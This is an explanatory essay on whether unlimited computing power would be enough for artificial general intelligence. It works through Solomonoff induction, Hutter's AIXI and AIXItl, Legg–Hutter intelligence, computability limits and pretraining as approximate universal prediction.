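# Would unlimited computing power be enough for artificial general intelligence?

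## The question and three meanings of abundant compute

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that performs about as well as people across nearly all cognitive tasks. Researchers have long disagreed about whether the main obstacle to building one is compute, the amount of calculation available to a program. Some have argued that it is, and that unlimited computing power would solve the problem, at least in principle. Others reply that a machine of unlimited power would still need a program, and that writing the program is the hard part.

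Suppose a programmer has a computer that can run as fast as they like, and wants it to play perfect chess. The program can list every legal move, every reply to each move, and so on until every possible game has ended. It then works backwards from the finished games and picks the move that leads to the best result the opponent cannot prevent. No real computer could finish the list, but the programmer needs no new idea to write the program. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, counted chess, Go and backgammon among the problems that infinite computing power makes trivial. They also named some that still seem difficult, such as predicting the stock market, driving a car or babysitting a nephew. The programmer can type in the rules of chess but not the rules for how a child behaves, so the program has to work those out from what it observes. A faster computer doesn't help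 the programmer decide how to write that part.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on making advanced AI safe, described a harder version of the case in its 2015 essay *MIRI's Approach*. A computer the size of Jupiter runs Python and has access to the internet and a number of robotic factories. Its goal is to fill the universe with as much diamond as possible, defined as carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. MIRI's answer was that nobody yet knew how to write the program. The essay did allow that brute force would handle a large class of other tasks, including answering questions about pictures or conversations, provided that an indestructible box scores each answer. The program would try every explanation of the box's behavior up to some level of complexity, keep the ones that fit, and give the answers they predict will score well. The diamond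 goal has no such score, so the program would have to identify carbon atoms in its own model of the world, and still be able to do so after learning that atoms consist of smaller particles. How far the computer would get therefore depends on the task, and doing well on reliably scored tasks is a much smaller achievement than pursuing a goal in the world.

### Two claims that are easy to confuse

The substantive claim, which may be false, is that enough compute would produce AGI. Marcus Hutter, the computer scientist who devised AIXI, came close to stating it. AIXI is a mathematical definition of an agent that plans to maximize reward in an unknown environment. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter wrote that with a reasonable computation time AIXI "would be a solution of AI", and that he had reduced the problem to "(mere) computational questions", though he granted that these questions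 are themselves highly complicated. In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), he suggested that past approaches to AI that looked promising and then failed may have been wrong, or may only have lacked the computing power.

Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, took the opposite view in a podcast interview from about 2021, Aventine's *The Likelihood and Risks of Superintelligent Machines*. "The faster the machine, the faster you get the wrong answer," he said. He thought that the hardware was probably sufficient already and that the field still needed perhaps five or ten conceptual breakthroughs. His view and Hutter's conflict less than they seem to, because Russell was talking about real machines running the algorithms of the day, while Hutter was talking about one particular program with no practical limit on its running time. Russell's remark applies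 to bad algorithms, and it doesn't show that every algorithm is bad.

The methodological claim is that researchers should design AGI as if compute were abundant, so that they can study the algorithm alone, and deal with compute limits afterwards. This is advice rather than a prediction, so one judges it by whether the people who follow it make progress. Hutter calls this approach top-down. A researcher starts from a general principle and derives workable approximations from it, much as chess programmers started with a full search of all possible games and cut it down with rules of thumb. MIRI gave this advice on the grounds that someone who cannot say how to write the program for a computer the size of Jupiter is probably not ready to design a practical version either.

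Neither claim implies the other. MIRI recommended the method while denying that anyone in 2015 could have produced AGI by brute force. That denial was part of its case for the method, because a problem that remains unsolved even with unlimited compute requires a new idea, not just more hardware. Someone could also consistently believe that enough compute would produce AGI and conclude that money should go to chips rather than theory. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report co-written by Hutter, offers some support for that position. It treats AIXI as the theoretical upper limit of machine intelligence and points to algorithms that get closer to it as compute grows, but concedes that this theory has arguably not been the main driver of modern AI.

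### Setting the bar and counting the compute

How much compute is enough depends on how AGI is defined. Genewein and colleagues place it at roughly the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks, and they expect the first such system to be better than people at many of them. Human brains are finite, so this is a finite target. Some definitions of general intelligence are more demanding. A contributor to an AGI mailing list, quoted in *AGI Mail-archiv (excerpt on AIXI)*, argued that the general problem of intelligence can't be solved without infinite computational resources, because a finite machine will always achieve some complex goals better than others. That may well be right if general intelligence must cover every possible goal. But people also fail that standard, so the argument does not count against AGI defined by human ability.

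An algorithm is a finite list of exact steps that leads from an input to an output, and a program is an algorithm written so that a machine can follow it. Computing work is usually measured in FLOP, or floating point operations. Each is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication. FLOP measure the total amount of work, while FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measure speed. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) explains the pair as a stock and a flow, like the water in a bath and the rate at which the tap runs. A machine that performs a quadrillion operations per second performs 86,400 quadrillion in a day, which has 86,400 seconds.

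Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, can on paper perform 1,979 trillion FLOP/s in low-precision arithmetic, according to *AI Chip Users Documentation* from Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks AI development. A person doing one sum every second would need about 63 million years to match what the chip can do in one second. Amounts of compute vary so widely that researchers often compare them by order of magnitude, which is a factor of ten. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) reported that one of the largest AI models of 2020 used 600,000 times the compute of the 2012 model that popularized deep learning, an increase of nearly six orders of magnitude.

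Compute is also used for two purposes, training a system and running it. Training means adjusting the system's internal settings, often billions of numbers, until it does well on a body of data. Running it, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls inference, means applying what it has learned to a new input. The largest training run known to Epoch AI, for the model Grok 4, took about 5×10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. A single H100 at its full theoretical speed would need some 8,000 years for that, and a million of them about three days. Lee's *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (2025) made a similar conversion, counting the runs one site could complete in a month. Each use of a system takes far less compute than training it, but the uses add up. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimated that OpenAI split its 2025 compute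 roughly evenly between research and development, which includes training, and serving its products to around a billion users.

"Unlimited compute" might mean unlimited compute for training, for running, or for both. The exhaustive chess program does no training and uses all its compute when it runs. A language model gets most of its abilities from training, and can then often solve harder problems if its operators let it calculate for longer on each one. A system with too little training data does not obviously gain much from running on a faster machine afterwards.

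### Three meanings of "abundant"

People who assume abundant compute have had at least three different machines in mind. The most extreme is the hypercomputer, which *Hypercomputer*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital, describes as an imaginary device that can answer questions no finite computer could, however large. The standard example is the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether any given program will eventually stop or run forever. If a program is still running after a trillion years, it could be about to stop or it could run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no ordinary program can decide every case.

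An unphysically large computer is finite but too big or too fast to exist in our universe. Arbital's *Unphysically large finite computer* guesses that clever engineering might get 10<sup>100</sup> computations out of our universe, while performing 10 to the power of 10<sup>100</sup> would require getting around proton decay and the second law of thermodynamics. Genewein and colleagues list some of the physical limits, including the speed of light, the minimum energy needed to erase information, and the maximum information in a finite region with finite energy. Taken literally, MIRI's Jupiter-sized computer need not exceed any of these limits, since objects of that size exist, but the essay uses it to stand for arbitrary amounts of computing power.

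Brain-scale compute, a far more modest amount, is enough computing power to match what the human brain does. Estimates vary widely. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) repeats a figure of about 10<sup>18</sup> operations per second, roughly the speed of Frontier, the most powerful supercomputer of 2023. By that estimate, brain-scale compute has existed for years.

An answer for one of these machines may not hold for another. A hypercomputer can solve the halting problem, but the programmer's machine cannot at any finite speed. AIXI as Hutter originally defined it also needs a hypercomputer, because Leike and Hutter proved that no finite computation can approximate it, although a program can approach a slightly relaxed version. So if AIXI is a solution to AI, it is first a solution for hypercomputers, and someone has to show separately that a finite machine can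 get some of the benefit.

Chess also shows that an algorithm that wins on an unphysically large computer may be close to useless on a brain-scale one that somebody could build. Exhaustive search would play perfectly on the unphysically large computer. But if each position offers about thirty legal moves and a brain-scale machine could examine 10<sup>18</sup> lines of play every second, which is generous, looking just ten moves ahead for each side would take around 11,000 years. Genewein and colleagues observe that brute-force search with more compute fails in virtually every realistic domain, including chess, and that the gains have come from making the search more efficient, for instance with learned estimates of how good a position is.

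Brain-scale compute is evidently enough for general intelligence in one case, the brain itself. It was not enough to make Frontier generally intelligent, because matching the brain's speed does not provide its algorithm or its years of experience. On an unphysically large computer, a programmer might hope to make up for that by searching through enormous numbers of candidate programs, provided there was some way to recognize a good one, whereas on a brain-scale machine the programmer would need to know roughly what to run. A program that works on a small computer will also work on a bigger one. The reverse does not follow, but most disputes about whether compute is "enough" involve someone assuming that it does.

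### What different kinds of evidence could settle

Some of the evidence is mathematical proof of what a precisely defined program would do on a hypercomputer or an unphysically large computer, but somebody still has to argue that the definition captures what people mean by intelligence. Arguments about method bear on the advice, not the prediction, and rest largely on whether working out a solution that needs too much computation has helped people find a practical one in the past. Theories of bounded intelligence challenge both claims because they treat coping with limited resources as part of intelligence. If these theories are right, a researcher who removes the limits is studying a different problem.

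Estimates of the brain's computing power can show whether existing hardware is in the right range, but they don't reveal the algorithm. In thought experiments, people imagine giving an old algorithm vastly more compute than anyone has and predict what would still go wrong. Nobody can run these experiments, so they are only as good as the judgment of the people making the predictions. Researchers can hold the data fixed, increase the compute and measure what improves, at least over the range they can afford. The record of AI progress covers a much wider range but is much harder to interpret. As Genewein and colleagues describe, hardware, spending and algorithms all improved over the same years, so crediting any one of them requires assumptions about the other two.

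## What theory proves about an agent with unlimited compute

The mathematical case for compute starts with a much narrower problem than intelligence, which is predicting how a sequence continues. Most people who see 2, 4, 6, 8 expect 10. Legg and Hutter (2007) point out in *Universal Intelligence* that the formula 2k<sup>4</sup> − 20k<sup>3</sup> + 70k<sup>2</sup> − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for k = 1 to 4, but then gives 58. People choose 10 because they prefer the simpler rule, a principle philosophers call Occam's razor. Unlimited compute doesn't remove the need for a preference among rules. Infinitely many rules fit the four numbers, and even if a computer could list them all, the programmer would still have to decide how much to trust each one.

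### Simplicity, measured in bits

In the 1960s the mathematician Ray Solomonoff worked out a general way to decide among explanations. He treated every possible explanation as a computer program, so that a simple explanation is one with a short program. The underlying measure is Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a given object. Legg and Hutter's example is a string of a trillion zeros, which has low complexity because a very short program can loop a trillion times and print a zero each time. A typical record of a trillion coin flips has no such pattern, so the shortest program that prints it is about as long as the record itself. The digits of π look random, but their complexity is much closer to that of the zeros. In *Machine Super Intelligence*, Legg (2008) estimated that a program for them would be at least ten times as long as one that prints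 only ones, which takes a single line of the programming language C.

An object's Kolmogorov complexity depends on the programming language. But a programmer can always write a translator from one language to another, so switching languages adds at most the length of the translator, which is the same for every object. No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in every case, because of the halting problem.

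A program's length can be turned into a probability by choosing each bit with a coin flip. The chance of producing one particular program of length l is then 2<sup>−l</sup>, which is 1/8 for a 3-bit program and 1/1,024 for a 10-bit program, and each extra bit halves it. Solomonoff used this probability as the program's prior, its weight before any data arrive. For the weights to add up to no more than one, no valid program may be the beginning of another. Solomonoff induction then discards every program whose output contradicts the data and predicts what comes next by combining the remaining programs' predictions in proportion to their weights.

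Suppose that only three programs exist, with lengths chosen for illustration:

| Program | Output | Starting weight | Share before any data | Share after seeing 1, 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 bits | 1 1 1 1 1 1 … | 1/8 | 32/41 | 0 |
| 5 bits | 1 0 1 0 1 0 … | 1/32 | 8/41 | 8/9 |
| 8 bits | 1 0 0 1 0 0 … | 1/256 | 1/41 | 1/9 |

A first digit of 1 rules out none of the programs. If the second digit is 0, the 3-bit program's weight drops to zero. The 5-bit and 8-bit programs keep their weights of 8/256 and 1/256, which are 8/9 and 1/9 of the remaining total. The predictor therefore gives the next digit an 8/9 chance of being 1. If that digit is 0, only the 8-bit program is left, and the predictor makes no more mistakes. In total, the predictor would make no wrong guesses if the 3-bit program were the true source, one if it were the 5-bit program, and two if it were the 8-bit program.

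### The bound on prediction errors

Solomonoff proved in 1978 that something similar holds when the predictor considers every program there is. Call the true process μ, and let S<sub>t</sub> be the expected squared gap between the predicted and the true probability of a particular value for the t-th digit. In the form that Legg gives, the theorem is:

S<sub>1</sub> + S<sub>2</sub> + S<sub>3</sub> + … ≤ (ln 2 / 2) × K(μ)

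K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the true process, and ln 2 / 2 is about 0.35. In the miniature case, if the 8-bit program is the true source, the errors add up to about 1.4 and the bound is 2.8. For a process that takes 1,000 bits to describe, the total is at most about 347, even if the sequence never ends. A prediction that misses the true probability by more than 0.1 adds more than 0.01 to the total, so the predictor can expect fewer than 35,000 such misses.

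The main step of the proof is that the true process is itself one of the candidates, with a weight of 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup>, so the weighted mixture gives any run of data at least that fraction of the probability the true process gives it. If the weight is 1/256, the mixture can never underrate the whole run by a factor of more than 256. Each bad prediction brings the mixture closer to that limit, and once it is reached, the remaining predictions have to be good.

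The true process can involve chance, provided that a program can compute the probabilities. A fair coin qualifies, although no short program could print the results of the flips. Even somebody who knew the true probabilities would often guess wrong with a noisy source, so the fair test of Solomonoff's method is how many more mistakes it makes than that person would. Hutter (2000) showed in *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability* that if a predictor that knows the true probabilities makes E mistakes, Solomonoff's makes at most H + √(4EH + H<sup>2</sup>) more. Here H is about 0.69 × K(μ), ignoring a fixed constant. If K(μ) is 1,000 bits and the informed predictor makes a million mistakes, the limit is about 53,000 extra mistakes, or 5%, and the percentage shrinks toward zero as the sequence gets longer. Hutter concluded that, apart from the computation,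 one could regard sequence prediction as essentially solved.

These theorems limit how many errors the predictor makes as data arrive. They assume unlimited compute, but the predictor still has to learn about the process by observing it. Background knowledge can reduce how much it has to learn. Hutter showed that if the first observation contains information that makes the process easier to describe, the limit falls to whatever complexity remains. A faster computer does not lower the limit, because the limit does not depend on how long the predictor takes to calculate.

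### Adding actions and rewards

Solomonoff's predictor makes forecasts but takes no actions. That is enough for predicting the movements of the planets, which the forecast doesn't affect, but a chess player has to choose moves, and each move changes what happens next. Hutter extended the theory to agents that act. At each step, the agent acts and the environment returns an observation and a numerical reward. The agent tries to get as much total reward as possible. In chess, the reward might be 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at all other times. Legg thought that a huge variety of tasks fit this format, from landing an airplane to writing a prize-winning novel.

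If the agent knew exactly how its environment worked, unlimited compute would be enough, as it is for the exhaustive chess program. Hutter's idea was to keep the exhaustive search and replace the known environment with Solomonoff's weighted mixture of all programs. The result is AIXI, which Hutter later wrote in one line:

a<sub>k</sub> := arg max<sub>a<sub>k</sub></sub> Σ<sub>o<sub>k</sub>r<sub>k</sub></sub> … max<sub>a<sub>m</sub></sub> Σ<sub>o<sub>m</sub>r<sub>m</sub></sub> [r<sub>k</sub> + … + r<sub>m</sub>] Σ<sub>q : U(q, a<sub>1</sub>…a<sub>m</sub>) = o<sub>1</sub>r<sub>1</sub>…o<sub>m</sub>r<sub>m</sub></sub> 2<sup>−ℓ(q)</sup>

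The letters a, o and r stand for an action, an observation and a reward, and their subscripts give the turn. The current turn is k, and m is the last turn of the agent's life. U is a universal computer, one that can run any program. Each q is a program that might be the agent's environment, and ℓ(q) is its length in bits.

The formula is easiest to read from the right. The last sum (Σ) adds up the weights 2<sup>−ℓ(q)</sup> of all the programs that, when fed the actions a<sub>1</sub> to a<sub>m</sub>, return exactly the observations and rewards o<sub>1</sub>r<sub>1</sub> to o<sub>m</sub>r<sub>m</sub>. These include everything that has already happened, so a program that gets any part of the past wrong is excluded, as the 3-bit program was. The square bracket holds the total reward from now until the end of the agent's life. To its left, each Σ averages over what the environment might do on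 one turn, and each max picks the best action for that turn. They alternate because the agent will see the result of one action before it chooses the next. The "arg max" at the front means AIXI takes the action that comes out best, and ":=" means "is by definition".

Genewein and colleagues describe three problems that such an agent has to solve: acting without knowing how the world works, giving up reward now for more later, and deciding when to explore. A small example shows how the formula handles all three. Suppose an agent's experience has left two candidate worlds, with shares of 8/9 and 1/9 as before, and it can pull one of two levers each turn. The left lever gives 1 point in either world. The right lever gives nothing in the likelier world and 3 points in the other. With one turn left, the agent expects 1 point from the left lever and 1/3 of a point from the right, so it pulls the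 left.

With ten turns left, the agent tries the right lever instead. Pulling the left lever every time would earn 10 points. Trying the right lever once would reveal which world the agent is in. Eight times out of nine, this wastes a turn and the agent ends up with 9 points, but one time out of nine, it can keep pulling the right lever and finish with 30. That averages 11.3 points. The same calculation favors trying the right lever whenever more than four turns remain.

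The agent explores because its search includes the later turns on which the information will be useful, so nobody has to program it to be curious. It stops exploring when nothing useful is left to find out. Genewein and colleagues contrast this with methods that give an agent a bonus reward for novelty, whether or not it helps.

The formula leaves one decision to the designer, who must choose the lifetime m or some other rule for weighing near rewards against distant ones. As the example shows, the agent's behavior can depend on this choice. In 2000 Hutter was not sure whether the choice was minor or would become a central topic. Genewein and colleagues say that no choice is uniquely best for tasks without an end.

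### What "optimal" means here

The claim that AIXI is optimal means that no agent has a higher expected total reward, averaged over all computable environments with each weighted by the prior. This is close to true by definition, since AIXI's formula selects the actions that maximize that average. In many individual environments, however, some other agent does better.

Legg illustrates this with an example from Hutter. An agent faces two unmarked doors. One leads to heaven, where rewards are plentiful forever, and the other to hell, where there are none. The agent can't come back from either. An agent with the right door built in always does perfectly, but AIXI has to guess, and it can't undo a wrong guess. No amount of compute would help, because AIXI has seen no evidence about which door is right. Every other agent faces the same limit. If the doors were swapped, the agent that always did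 perfectly would always go to hell, and no single agent can be sure of reaching heaven in both versions.

Legg and Hutter argue that intelligence should mean choosing what is likely to succeed given the evidence, and AIXI is optimal in that sense. Such a choice can still turn out badly. In their example, a stranger lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or no?" about each, handing over the note after every yes and keeping it after every no. By the thirteenth note, a sensible player always says yes, but the stranger plans to shoot anyone who says yes to that one. A less intelligent player who hadn't noticed the pattern might say no and survive.

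Hutter also proved stronger results, which Legg summarizes. AIXI is Pareto optimal, which means that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. This guarantee is fairly weak, because many agents can have the property at once, and Legg noted that all general agents could still typically do badly. A more informative theorem covers classes of environments in which some general agent can eventually learn to do as well as an agent that knew the environment from the start. Hutter proved that a version of AIXI built for any such class will also learn to do that well. Legg and Hutter list prediction, classification and some standard kinds of decision problem among these classes. The two-door example is not included, because a single mistake there is permanent.

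AIXI has no guarantee of learning quickly. In prediction, the complexity of the process being predicted is enough to limit the total error. Hutter found that once an agent acts, complexity alone gives no useful limit on how much reward it will miss. The example of the two doors again shows why, since the environment is very simple but a wrong guess loses an enormous amount of reward.

Predicting well also doesn't guarantee choosing well. AIXI's predictions become accurate for the events that actually occur, but to choose an action it also needs to know what its other options would lead to, and Hutter's convergence theorem doesn't cover that. An agent that never opens a certain door may never learn what is behind it. In 2000 Hutter wrote that he expected AIXI to be universally optimal, meaning that no program could learn significantly faster from the same number of interactions. This was his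 main claim, but he supported it by analogy with the prediction results, without a proof. In 2008 Legg reported that fast learning of the kind Solomonoff had proved for prediction was impossible in some settings and an open question in others.

AIXI would also start out knowing almost nothing. In 2012 Hutter imagined a humanoid robot controlled by AIXI and concluded that it would need a teacher at first, or it would run out of battery. Because AIXI starts with so little knowledge, Genewein and colleagues say that the fair comparison is between AIXI and the procedure that trains a language model, or between a trained model and an AIXI that has seen the same data. A more specialized method may still beat AIXI on a particular set of tests, since AIXI is only certain to do better eventually, as the range of tasks widens.

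### A measure of intelligence with AIXI at the top

Legg and Hutter turned the same mathematics into a definition of intelligence. They began with an informal one, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and wrote it as:

Υ(π) := Σ<sub>μ∈E</sub> 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> V<sub>μ</sub><sup>π</sup>

Here π is the agent, and E is the set of all computable environments in which the total reward never exceeds 1. V<sub>μ</sub><sup>π</sup> is the total reward the agent can expect in environment μ, and 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> gives simpler environments more weight. The sum, Υ (upsilon), is the agent's universal intelligence, which researchers now usually call the Legg–Hutter score.

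Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because it depends on Kolmogorov complexity, which is uncomputable, but Legg and Hutter could compare some simple agents. Deep Blue, IBM's world-class chess computer, scores very low because chess is only one environment and has a small weight. A much cruder program scores higher because it can exploit simple patterns in a great many environments. It keeps a table of which actions have led to which rewards, picks the action that looks best 90% of the time, and acts at random otherwise.

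A longer memory raises the crude program's score again, and so does planning ahead. In one of the test environments, an agent can rest at the bottom of a playground slide for a small reward, or climb up for no reward and then slide down for a reward about sixteen times as large. An agent that considers only the next reward will keep resting, except when it occasionally climbs at random.

AIXI has the highest possible score on Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence. This is weaker evidence of its intelligence than it sounds, because they derived the measure from an earlier ranking of agents that Hutter had built to match AIXI's equations. The theorem therefore shows that AIXI is intelligent in the ordinary sense only if the formula captures what people mean by the word. The formula does rank simple agents sensibly, which is a point in its favor. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge the objection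 that average performance over all computable worlds may not be what matters for building systems that are useful in this one. They use the score mainly to support the idea that intelligence is a continuum that could include people, AGI and more capable systems, and they don't calculate where human ability lies on it.

### Is the rest only a matter of computation?

Hutter's remark that he had reduced AI to "(mere) computational questions" comes from the 2000 paper. Just before it, he had suggested speeding up a computable but hopelessly slow relative of AIXI with heuristic search, genetic algorithms and better theorem provers, which are AI research problems in their own right. He admitted that he seemed to have moved the AI problem to a different level, and that this shift "presents, in no way, a solution". He still thought the reduction was worthwhile, because every other general system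 he knew of either made further assumptions about its environment or lacked a clear claim to be optimal, and because a formal theory is often a big step toward solving a problem even when nobody can compute its answers.

*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* puts more weight on AIXI as a definition of the AI problem. Hutter argued in it that tasks like driving a car stay hard with unlimited compute, partly because the problem itself is hard to state exactly. By 2012 he was calling AIXI a mathematical "solution", in quotation marks, and describing it as more a theory or formal definition than an algorithm.

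In the summary of his thesis, which Hutter supervised, Legg wrote: "Surely then artificial intelligence has been solved? Not quite." His reason was that the theory assumes infinite computational resources, so nobody can run these agents as they stand. Researchers had tried to scale the ideas down, but none of the resulting methods had come into mainstream use, and the theory had served mainly as a tool for studying what extremely intelligent machines would be like. He thought the key question was how to make something like AIXI work efficiently, and that nobody could predict when a breakthrough might come.

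Hutter and Legg therefore claimed less than the phrase "mere computational questions" suggests on its own. They had a precise description of an agent that would learn whatever its rewards and observations allowed, and they said they had no practical way to build it. The description also works only if the agent is given a reward, so it doesn't help with a goal that comes without one, like MIRI's diamonds.

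### Pretraining as approximate universal prediction

In 2026 Genewein and colleagues, including Legg and Hutter, connected the theory to how companies build AI by suggesting that training a large predictor can be seen as a resource-limited approximation of universal prediction. In pretraining, the longest stage in making a typical language model, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across much of the internet. Training adjusts the model to reduce its log loss, which is higher when the model gave a lower probability to the text that actually came next. If that probability was 8/9, the loss is 0.17 bits, and if it was 1/9, the loss is 3.17 bits. Software can use the model's predictions to store a text in about as many bits as its total loss, so a better predictor is also a better compressor. The limit of compression is the data's Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of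 the shortest program that reproduces the data.

The three-program example shows how training could replace Solomonoff's weighted vote. Suppose a developer trains a network on many sequences from those programs, in the proportions 32 to 8 to 1. Of every nine sequences that begin 1, 0, eight continue with 1. The network gets the lowest loss by giving that digit a probability of 8/9, the same as Solomonoff's method gives. Nobody has to list the programs or calculate their weights when the network runs, because it learned the probability during training. Researchers call this amortized inference, since the computation done in training is spread over all the later predictions.

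Genewein and colleagues base the general argument on four papers. They cite *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024), by Grau-Moya, Genewein, Hutter and colleagues, for the claim that a large enough network trained in this way could in principle reach the universal limit. They cite *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* (2026), by Genewein, Grau-Moya, Wenliang and colleagues, for the claim that pretraining on internet-scale data approximates universal compression, and does so better as the scale increases. The other two papers, *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (2023), by Catt, Grau-Moya, Hutter and colleagues, and *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026), by Kim and Lee, are about agents. According to Genewein and colleagues, this work showed that the predictor could in principle do most of what AIXI requires.

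Together these claims suggest that a developer could train the most general predictor that the available compute allows, then add planning and search when the system runs, much as AIXI combines a universal predictor with an exhaustive search. Genewein and colleagues think this lends some support to the idea that current methods could go quite far toward general intelligence. They don't know how closely today's AI agents follow this approach, or to what extent further training with rewards teaches models to plan without added search.

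Their arguments hold only if the network can represent the right predictor and the training procedure is powerful enough to find it. Today's models still have clear weaknesses in learning continuously, handling very long inputs and planning reliably. They say their arguments are neither complete nor conclusive, and they accept that fundamental shortcomings of current methods might soon become apparent. They compare the theory to thermodynamics, which describes the limits of engines but not how to build a modern one.

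The proportions in the training data matter too. In the example, the developer chose them to match Solomonoff's weights, but on the internet they depend on what people have written and how much of it. A model trained on the internet therefore learns weights that reflect human interests rather than program length. That may well make the model more useful to people, but it also loosens the connection to the theorems. Genewein and colleagues suggest that collecting as much data as possible from interesting sources may be the practical way to choose a prior.

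The argument also doesn't establish how fast the approximation improves. A model could get closer to universal prediction with every increase in compute and still be very far from it at any scale anyone can afford. Genewein and colleagues list, as an open research question, how to predict the quality of the approximation from the compute budget. Until that question is answered, the theory gives a reason to expect larger models to do better, but no estimate of how much compute AGI would take.

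## Why the theoretical agent does not settle the matter

AIXI cannot run on any finite computer, so the theorems about it describe an agent that nobody could build. By itself this is a weak objection, because an approximation may be good enough, just as engineers need only a few of the digits of π. The more important questions are whether a finite computer could closely approximate AIXI and whether the approximation would be useful.

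### Degrees of uncomputability

The digits of π are computable, because a program can produce as many of them as anyone asks for and then stop. The halting problem, which is the problem of deciding whether a given program will ever stop, is not computable. But it is limit-computable, meaning that an ordinary program can make guesses that eventually settle on the right answer in every case. The guessing program runs the given program, answers "runs forever" while it keeps going, and switches to "stops" if it stops. The answer changes at most once, but someone who still sees "runs forever" can't tell whether it is final. Some problems, such as deciding whether a program would stop on every possible input, are not even limit-computable.

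Leike and Hutter argued that any ideal of a perfect agent must be at least limit-computable, since an ideal that no program can approach would be useless as a guide to practical research. Solomonoff induction meets this standard. A program can run all the candidate programs a little at a time and add up the weights of those that have reproduced the data so far, and the total climbs toward its true value. A prediction is one such total divided by another, so it may move up and down, but it eventually settles. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) classifies several versions of Solomonoff's prior by their computability. A version that leaves out every program that eventually stops producing output is not limit-computable, because no program can reliably identify which ones to leave out.

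In 2000 Hutter described AIXI as something a program could approach through a series of trial answers, though far too slowly to be useful. This was slightly too optimistic. Leike (2016) showed in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* that AIXI in its standard form cannot be approached this way (it is not limit-computable), but that versions that come within any chosen margin of the best expected reward can be.

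One obstacle is that two actions can be equally good. Suppose an agent can press either of two buttons, each worth exactly 0.7. As a program refines its estimates, the left button might come out ahead, then the right, then the left again, without end. Either choice would be fine, but the program can't establish that the two are equal, so its answer may never settle. If the designer accepts any action within, say, 0.01 of the best, the program can settle once its estimates are accurate enough. The other obstacle is that the standard formula for an agent with an endless future counts only futures in which the environment keeps responding forever, which no program can check. Leike and Hutter avoided this problem by defining the agent's expected reward one turn at a time.

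| Level | What an ordinary program can do | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Computable | Give the right answer and stop | Digits of π, perfect chess |
| Limit-computable | Revise its answer until it settles, without knowing when it has | Halting problem, Solomonoff's predictions, near-optimal AIXI |
| Neither | Produce guesses that may never settle on the right answer | Whether a program stops on every input, AIXI in its standard form |

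So a computer of any finite speed would give only provisional answers from near-optimal AIXI. In any given situation, some finite amount of computing would be enough to make the answer final. But no program can work out that amount in every case, because Leike and Hutter also proved that near-optimal AIXI is not computable.

A finite program can do almost as well as AIXI. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, pointed out that a table could list what AIXI would do in every possible situation up to some fixed turn. If the agent gives little weight to the distant future, a long enough table brings its Legg–Hutter score as close to AIXI's as desired. The table would be enormous, but looking up an action would require hardly any calculation. However, no general procedure can fill in the table and detect when it has finished. In this case, the programmer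 lacks the right program, and a faster machine to run it on would not help.

### What a computable version costs

Hutter also designed AIXItl, a relative of AIXI that always finishes its calculations. It considers only programs up to l bits long and allows each one t steps of computing per turn. These programs are complete strategies for choosing actions, whereas AIXI's candidates are possible environments. On each turn, a program outputs an action and a rating, its estimate of the total reward it will earn from then on.

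It would be simple to follow whichever program gives the highest rating, but a worthless program that always printed an enormous number would then win. Hutter's solution was to admit only programs with a mathematical proof that they never overrate themselves, meaning that the rating never exceeds the reward that AIXI's own prior would lead one to expect. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Before its first turn, AIXItl goes through every string of bits of a chosen length, checks which ones are valid proofs that some program never overrates itself, and keeps those programs.
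2. It discards any program longer than l bits.
3. On each turn, it runs all the remaining programs on everything that has happened so far. If one has not finished after t steps, AIXItl stops it and sets its rating to zero.
4. It takes the action proposed by the program with the highest rating, receives the next observation and reward, and goes back to step 3.

Hutter proved that AIXItl rates at least as highly as any program that meets the limits and has a short enough proof, and that its behavior approaches AIXI's as the limits grow. He wrote that, roughly speaking, if an AI problem has a computable solution, this algorithm is one. That may be the strongest theoretical support for the claim that enough compute would produce AGI, if the computer can be larger than physics allows.

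But the guarantee depends on the proofs. A perfect simulation of a clever person would behave intelligently, but it probably wouldn't include a provable estimate of its future reward. It could satisfy the rule by always rating itself at zero, but AIXItl would then use any program with a higher rating instead. Hutter's list of limitations and open questions includes the need for programs to rate themselves and the possibility that a good program has no short proof.

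The computing time per turn is of order t × 2<sup>l</sup>, because there are 2<sup>l</sup> strings of l bits and each may run for t steps. A limit of 1,000 bits allows only very short programs, about the length of 125 characters of text, but there are still about 10<sup>301</sup> candidates. The bound includes all of them, although some would not have a suitable proof.

Physics limits how much of this computation any machine could do. Genewein and colleagues mention Bremermann's limit, a maximum speed of computation that follows from quantum mechanics and the equivalence of mass and energy. It is about 1.4 × 10<sup>50</sup> bits per second for each kilogram of computer. The observable universe contains roughly 10<sup>53</sup> kilograms of ordinary matter and is 13.8 billion years old. If all that matter had been computing at the maximum rate since the Big Bang, it would have performed around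 10<sup>121</sup> operations, more than Arbital's guess of 10<sup>100</sup>. AIXItl would need 10<sup>180</sup> times as many to spend just one step on each 1,000-bit candidate in a single turn.

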